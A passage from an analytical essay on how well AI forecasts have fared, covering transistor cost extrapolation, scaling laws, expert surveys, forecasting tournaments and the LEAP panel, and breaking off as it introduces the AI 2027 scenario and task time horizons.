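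Transistors are the most useful case for AI. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the log of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, which halves the cost about every 17 months, and $K$ was 0.24. For a forecaster with 20 years of data looking 20 years ahead, the quantity under the root is 20 + 400/20 = 40, so the spread is 0.24 × 6.32, or about 1.52. A 95% range extends 2.09 times that on either side, or 3.2. (The multiplier is above the usual 1.96 because the forecaster must also estimate $K$.) Since $e^{3.2}$ is about 24, the range runs from about 1/24 of the forecast cost to 24 times it.

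A range this wide is still useful because the central forecast is a 22,000-fold fall in transistor cost, and even the bad end is a fall of more than 900-fold. Dividing the error by the yearly improvement converts it into years: 3.2/0.50 is about 6, so transistors would reach a given price within about six years of the forecast date, early or late.

The same calculation for other products shows why dates are easier to predict when a trend is fast. Every row assumes 20 years of data and a 20-year horizon.

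| Product | Yearly fall in log cost | *K* | 95% range in cost, either way | 95% range in date, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 24 times | 6 years |
| Hard drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 69 times | 7 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 150 times | 11 years |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 7 times | 20 years |
| Polystyrene | 0.06 | 0.09 | 3 times | 20 years |

The price of polystyrene in 20 years is much easier to forecast than the price of a transistor, but the year polystyrene will reach a given price is much harder to predict. Its cost falls so slowly that a small error in the forecast price shifts that year by decades.

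These ranges are too narrow because they leave out the correlation between shocks. With the correlation that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the transistor range widens to a factor of about 74 in cost and nearly nine years in date.

The amount of data matters too. With only five yearly changes instead of 20, and independent shocks, the range would span a factor of about 780 in cost and 13 years in date. Older data helps only if the underlying rate has stayed the same. That seems to have been roughly true, since the errors shrank about as much as the formula implies when Farmer and Lafond increased $m$ from 4 to 16.

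For a forecast 40 years ahead, the same 20 years of transistor data give a range of about a factor of 245 in cost, or about 11 years in date, and correlated shocks widen the date range to about 15 years. These figures are less reliable than the 20-year ones. Farmer and Lafond found that including horizons beyond 20 years made very little difference to their results, but they had much less data there, and only one of their 53 products, milk, has a record long enough to test a 40-year forecast. The formula also assumes that the same process continues throughout the forecast. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over longer periods found faster than exponential improvement, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

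Kurzweil drew the opposite lesson from the long record and built acceleration into his formula, which then overestimated the growth in computing per dollar from 2005 to 2023 by a factor of about 20. Extending the transistor rate over the same 18 years gives an 8,100-fold increase, while he reported an actual increase of 11,200-fold. The plain trend is therefore off by a factor of only 1.4, though this is a rough check because transistors are not the same as computing. A forecaster who claims that progress will accelerate should first show that including acceleration would have improved past forecasts.

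### Does time or production make things cheaper?

A forecaster who extends Moore's law assumes that costs fall as time passes. One who uses Wright's law, also called the experience curve, assumes instead that unit cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying aeroplanes.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several such rules in 2013, on nearly the same data that Farmer and Lafond used, and found that Moore's law and Wright's law were roughly tied as the most accurate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the two again on 51 products and also found them about equally accurate. Total production of most of these products grew at a fairly steady exponential rate. When that happens, the two laws give the same forecast, so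 the data can't show which is right. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, both laws predict that the cost will fall by 20% every two years.

The laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. Suppose that, in the same example, production starts to double every four years. After 20 years, the cost would be 11% of its starting level under Moore's law (ten cuts of 20%) and 33% under Wright's law (five cuts), about three times as high.

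This matters for AI forecasts because spending on AI chips has grown extremely fast and can't outgrow the economy forever. If making more chips lowers their price, a slowdown in spending would mean that developers buy fewer chips and that chips get cheaper more slowly. Quiggin's economic objection to Kurzweil would then apply to the price trend as well as to spending. But Wright's law is hard to use in forecasts because it requires future production figures. Lafond and colleagues tested it using the true figures for the years they were forecasting, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Causation can also run from price to production, since people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

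### How trends fail

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The heat a transistor gives off is proportional to its capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times the number of switches per second:

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30%, its capacitance and voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values, and it can switch 1.43 times as fast. Heat per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about 0.49 of its old value. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49, so the chip runs faster and gets no hotter.

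This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005. Very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and engineers could no longer lower the voltage. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage doubles the heat per unit of area if the clock speed still rises. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 100 megahertz in 1994 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Another decade at that rate would have taken them to about 144 gigahertz, but in 2014 they ran at about 4.4 gigahertz.

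Transistors kept shrinking after Dennard scaling ended, and chip makers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. This suits neural networks because their arithmetic splits easily into parts that run side by side. A forecast of computing per dollar would therefore have stayed accurate, while a forecast of single-processor speed would have failed, although both trends looked like safe exponentials in 2004. Hindcasting on clock speeds would have given no warning of this, but an engineer who knew why the speeds were rising could have given one by checking how much further the voltage could fall.

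A trend can also mislead because of how people choose its points. Charts of AI progress usually show the best model at each date, and different companies may have made those models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the AI blogger nostalgebraist examines the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The top score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but only OpenAI's progress had sped up. Anthropic's progress kept its earlier pace until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. Someone who mistook these for two successive doublings of the whole industry's pace would expect progress at four times the original rate. According to nostalgebraist, each company's pace doubled only once, approximately, and Anthropic's speed-up may simply come from the same change in training methods, made later.

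Technology occasionally jumps far ahead of a trend. In 2020 AI Impacts published a study of a few dozen historical trends, looking for sudden jumps. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons did this for explosive power per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph did it for the speed of sending a message across the ocean. The researchers looked for likely jumps, so the share of trends that had one is probably higher in the study than in technology generally.

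Farmer and Lafond's formula treats sudden large jumps in progress as practically impossible. For transistors, with a standard deviation $K$ of 0.24, ten extra years of progress in a single year would be a shock of about 21 standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such extreme shocks in their own data, and I think the two results are compatible.

A product's average cost rarely jumps because it depends on many factories and buyers. AI ability at the frontier is more like a performance record, which a single machine can break.

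### From computing to ability

Cheaper hardware matters for human-level AI only if developers can use it to build more capable models, and the best-documented link between hardware and ability is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

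$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39.

Researchers have found that loss falls predictably as the computation used in training, $C$, grows. These "scaling laws" usually have this form:

$$L = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

Loss cannot fall below $L_\infty$ because the text itself is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computation closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the loss and $L_\infty$. If that fraction is a third, a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.20, then 0.13, then 0.09. Loss should therefore fall more and more slowly, even with computation growing exponentially.

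The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster in 2026, although scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The evaluation group METR, where Ajeya Cotra now works, analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and then rose at a rate of about 17% a year.

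The break is large, but its exact size depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times. It also reports that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code used for the measurements was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, its progress before 2026 would look slower than it was.

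gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once with much more computing power. If so, the new slope includes a lot of catching up. Averaged over the four years from GPT-3.5 to late 2026, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate. Less than a year of data can't show which rate will last, so extending either one for a decade would be mostly guesswork.

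Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave much of AI's progress unexplained. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in loss, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training after pretraining that rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Pretraining loss was a good guide to capability while developers made most of their gains in pretraining, but it became a worse one when they found another way to improve their models.

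Forecasters can instead extend a measure of ability directly, but different measures show different trends. According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration by comparing how well different trend curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, a method similar to hindcasting. Three of its four measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. For the fourth, the best fit was a straight line. That measure allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

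These scores also lack natural units. A doubling in the computing a dollar buys has a clear meaning, but nobody can say whether going from 127 to 149 is as big a step as going from 149 to 171. Stretching one part of the scale can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one without any change in the models.

Part of the gap between hardware and ability comes from using computation more efficiently, and that trend is also hard to extend. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, compared with about fivefold under Cotra's 2020 assumption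 that it would double every two and a half years. But Patel and Han's largest training runs used about two million times less computation than GPT-4's, and they tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions. Gains from cleaning up data may also run out, and a curve of past gains wouldn't show that in advance.

Hardware is the best-tested part of a forecast of human-level AI. For a 20-year forecast of when transistors will reach a given price, the 95% range is six to nine years either way, and thousands of past forecasts support the method behind it. The least-tested part is the step from hardware to ability. No measure of general AI ability goes back 20 years, so nobody can yet check a 20-year forecast of one against past data. Even if such a measure were as steady as transistor costs, five years of data would leave a 20-year forecast uncertain by about 13 years either way, and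 the break in OpenAI's loss suggests that AI progress is not that steady.

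## How surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI have fared

Researchers often ask people for their judgement instead of extending a trend. They have collected published predictions, surveyed thousands of AI researchers and run tournaments with scored questions. The dates people give for human-level AI vary by decades depending on how the question is worded. On short-range questions whose answers are now known, forecasters since 2022 have mostly expected slower AI progress than occurred.

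### Published predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, who organised the gradings of Kurzweil, and the researcher Kaj Sotala studied 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and laypeople gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open.

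Forecasts that human-level AI is about 20 years away are suspicious because people have kept making them for 60 years. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, a forecast of "15 to 25 years" would be right only if made between 2005 and 2015, so everyone who gave that forecast between 1950 and 2004 would be wrong. The pattern suggests that many forecasters were picking a comfortably distant date rather than estimating one, but it can't show that any particular forecast is wrong.

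AI Impacts later corrected errors in the collection and removed duplicates. It also replaced each forecast's single year with two: the last year in which the forecaster thought human-level AI unlikely and the first in which they thought it likely. It found that researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave clearly earlier dates than other AI researchers. Armstrong and Sotala had pooled the two groups, which may be why their experts' forecasts looked so much like laypeople's. AI Impacts also found that people who published predictions expected human-level AI sooner than similar people who answered surveys. People who expect it in 20 years usually have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 100.

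Surveys reduce this problem because they also reach people who would never have published a date. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London in 1972, and that most thought something like human-level AI would take at least 50 years. They were far more cautious than Simon and Good, and they were right, since it had not arrived by 2022.

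But surveys can have selection problems too. In a 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI.

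### How a survey produces a date

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had published at the top AI conferences. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, describes the newer definition as more demanding.

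AI Impacts asks researchers about AI timelines in two ways. Some get fixed probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and name the year by which the chance will reach each one. Others get fixed years and give a probability for each. The two versions ask about the same belief, but answers based on fixed years tend to imply later dates.

Each person therefore gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Turning thousands of these into one date takes two more steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines both steps, which involve judgement. Suppose a researcher gives a 30% chance within 40 years and says nothing about later dates. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, the total probability reaches 50% after 78 years. If the yearly chance rises in proportion to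 the time elapsed, the total reaches 50% after 56 years. The researcher named neither date, so the 22-year difference comes entirely from the choice of curve.

The wording of the milestone matters even more. AI Impacts asks some researchers about "full automation of labor" instead, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047, but the same chance of machines doing all occupations only by 2116.

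These two answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Both questions are about what machines could do, not what employers will choose to use, but people who picture a surgeon or a judge may think about regulation, trust and the small duties that the word "task" leaves out. Anyone who quotes 2047 as "the expert forecast" should add that the answer to a nearly equivalent question was 2116.

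| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | All tasks, better and more cheaply | about 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | All tasks, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | All tasks, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | All occupations, better and more cheaply | 2164 |
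| AI Impacts, 2023 | All occupations, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The "all tasks" date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Individual researchers can also change their minds while the average stays stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019, in which researchers contacted for the first time gave 2060, close to the 2016 result. But a group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, shortly before AI began to progress much faster than they expected.

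### Checking the milestones

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, and these are easier to check. In 2016, researchers were asked about 32 of them. By late 2026 the results look like this for some of the best known:

| Milestone | Survey | Median date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant | 2016 | about 2022 | Late: robots missed the date |
| Translate languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Roughly on time |
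| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | about 2050 | More than 20 years early |
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2023 | by 2028 | Early |
| Solve a famous open mathematics problem | 2024 | about 2054 | 28 years early |

Most of this table makes the researchers look too cautious, but the comparison is biased because, as of 2026, a milestone they dated 2050 can only be early or still open. If they dated other milestones too early, many of those errors won't be visible for decades. The first three rows are a fairer test because their dates have passed or are passing now. Of those milestones, one was late, one was early and one was about right. The late one needed a robot, which fits the pattern in Kurzweil's record.

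Surveyed researchers' forecast for mathematics was far too late. The 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the median answer as about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

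The researchers' median forecast for the milestone was 2054, 30 years away, but it happened in 21 months. One surprise does not prove that they were badly calibrated, because a median of 2054 leaves room for some chance of success by 2026. But the typical forecast was still off by about 28 years, even though the respondents build AI systems and the milestone was less than two years away.

### The 2022 tournament

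Surveys rarely reward respondents for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tried to do so by giving 169 participants incentives to forecast accurately and write persuasive arguments. The participants included experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on world politics. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants forecast and debated for four months.

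By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' probabilities for the AI progress that occurred. Three of the four questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

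| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these probabilities give average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. However, the four outcomes are closely related, since the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would equal the chance of the least likely one, about 1 in 12 for the experts and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters. The true figures are somewhere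 in between, and the superforecasters did badly by either measure.

Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

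The experts were therefore more optimistic about technology in both cases. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. They may have done better on AI because they knew the field, or because experts tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on. Four related AI questions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

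The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that predicts no nuclear attack scores well nearly every year but gives no warning before the year it fails. Superforecasters also tended to expect little change, which served them well on most subjects, so they could miss badly on AI and still do about as well as experts overall.

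The institute wanted to know whether people who are accurate in the short run hold distinctive views about long-run risks. If the best forecasters all thought that AI was very likely, or very unlikely, to cause a catastrophe by 2100, that would be a reason to listen to them. The correlations between measured accuracy and beliefs about risk were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation beyond about 0.15 in either direction would normally have been statistically significant, so a strong relationship is unlikely.

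A relationship with true skill could be stronger, because 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. Random error in a measurement shrinks its correlations with everything else:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in skill rather than luck. If it were 25%, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. Short-run skill could still matter for long-run judgement, but nobody can use this result to claim that the best short-run forecasters share their view of the distant future.

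### One year ahead

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark results much more accurately when they looked only one year ahead. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people about what would happen by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. Most respondents had found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

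| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
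| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast came within a percentage point of the actual score, which rose 20-fold, but many respondents answered after OpenAI had announced its o3 model. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the announcement came during that time. That model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to nearly 72%, so people who answered afterwards had much less of the year's progress left to predict.

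Among the measures of AI's growth, forecasts were furthest off for revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure would have given just $19.2 billion. Even people who expected human-level AI within a few years underestimated how quickly customers' spending would grow, though they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

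The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but the weapons rating would also go up if a model could help a beginner make a known one.

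The most informative result for long-range forecasting is that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some forecasters expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but still put human-level AI decades away, because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real jobs, and a year of benchmark results can't settle whether they are right.

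### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a larger group since June 2025, made up of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the project, usually called LEAP. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The same people answer repeatedly, so researchers can see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right.

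The early results again show that people expected too little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI overcame the real differences between Olympiad and Millennium problems within about a year, though the sceptics had sensible reasons for doubt. One mathematician had noted that Olympiad problems take talented students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while Millennium problems can take whole careers. Others had thought that AI would need an entirely new design.

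Some forecasts were low partly because the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Several panellists thought this delay made 2027 or even 2030 nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. A forecaster who gave a low number for that reason may have been right about the prize even if they were badly wrong about AI.

Todd, an AI writer and panellist, scored his own forecasts. He had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. But AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies may turn out too high.

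He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps, but early gains tend to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes lead forecasters to underestimate progress when it is speeding up. A few forecasters instead expected progress to be faster than it was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the scenario *AI 2027* made this error.

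The panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Participants forecast the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best model at the time could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

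The median expert also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. At the pace METR reported in 2025, one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in about ten months, in early 2027. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or did not extend the trend.

### What the panel's AGI date means

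In the same wave, the institute asked when AGI would exist. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

These dates are easy to misread, because panellists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 and then gave a date on the assumption that it would. The median expert gave 80% for the first part. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%. Since the experts put 75% at 2065, that happens in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the medians may come from different people.)

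The question also asked whether most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which is a convenient way to settle a vague question but can cause confusion. In its first report, in 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario thinks it has almost no chance of being the most popular choice. Someone else could answer 23% because they see a small chance that nearly everyone will choose it. After readers pointed out the error, the institute changed its wording to describe predicted shares of the panel.

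Short summaries can also omit other details that change the meaning of a forecast. The institute reported that superforecasters expected AI to beat their score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, earlier than experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them thought an early win would mean little. The benchmark has many questions about weather, sport and finance, where AI has better access to data, and it tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may win by luck. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the answer.

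Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact. On a ten-point scale where 8 means a "technology of the century", such as electricity, their average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. Later survey waves included questions about major risks from AI and about the health and wealth it might bring, and most of those forecasts will take years to score.

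### A date that keeps moving

On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, the forecast date for general AI has moved much more than in the surveys. It went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2030 by early 2025. Metaculus's definition requires a machine that passes a two-hour Turing test, does well on exams and programming problems, and can assemble a model car. The robotics requirement could therefore delay the date even if AI could already do every office job.

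Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, and language models gave forecasters a great deal of new evidence in those five years. But large changes that go mostly in one direction suggest a problem. If forecasters can expect that next year's evidence will bring their date forward again, they should bring it forward now. In probabilities, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make tomorrow:

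$$P_{\text{today}} = E[P_{\text{tomorrow}}]$$

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects to say 50% next year should already be saying 50%. A run of surprises can still move forecasts in the same direction several times. But the shift in forecast dates from 2070 to 2030 is no reason to subtract another ten years, unless there is reason to think that forecasters are still reacting too slowly. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts are some evidence that experts are still underreacting.

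If the combined result of hundreds of forecasts can shift from 2070 to 2030 in five years, both dates were uncertain by at least several decades. Reporting only a single year leaves out that uncertainty.

### From one year to twenty

Good one-year forecasts would support a 20-year forecast if errors stayed small as the horizon grew. How much the errors grow depends on whether they cancel out. On the revenue question, the result was 1.9 times the median forecast. If forecasters made an error of that size each year, independently and in either direction, the typical error after 20 years would be a factor of about 18. If they underestimated growth by the same factor every year, the error would be a factor of 1.9²⁰, or about 380,000. Revenue can't keep exceeding forecasts by that much for 20 years, because it would outgrow the world economy. Its growth must slow at some point, and no number of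 accurate one-year forecasts can show when.

A 20-year forecast of human-level AI also depends on questions that hardly affect one-year forecasts, such as whether progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work and whether the last few human abilities will be much harder to match. The AI Digest respondents who disagreed most about those questions made equally accurate predictions for 2025. Tetlock's 25-year study comes closest to directly testing forecasts this long, but it covered borders and nuclear weapons, which change slowly.

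Short-range results can still help readers choose between forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A reader who initially trusted the two groups equally would estimate 5%. The experts' probabilities for the four AI outcomes fitted events 4 to 65 times as well as the superforecasters' did, depending on how closely the outcomes were linked. If the reader shifts their trust toward the experts in the same proportion, the estimate rises to between 7% and 9%.

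Because this forecast is an average of the two groups' answers, it can't rise above 9%. But the same results suggest that the experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Readers who agree would need a forecast above 9%, and the tournament doesn't show how far above. The forecasting question is due to resolve by 2030, which will provide one of the first tests of AI forecasts made eight years ahead.

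## How to check detailed models and scenarios as events unfold

Readers can check a detailed scenario's claims every few months, whereas they can't score a survey question about 2030 until 2030. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. It describes a fictional company, "OpenBrain", whose AI systems take over its programming early in 2027, then its research, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and published the models behind its dates.

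The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one the group thought most likely. Their medians were later, but many readers took the title as their forecast. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still think the event will very likely come after 2027.

### Task time horizons

The group's models start from the task time horizon, a measure that METR introduced in March 2025. METR gives AI systems a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. For each AI it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

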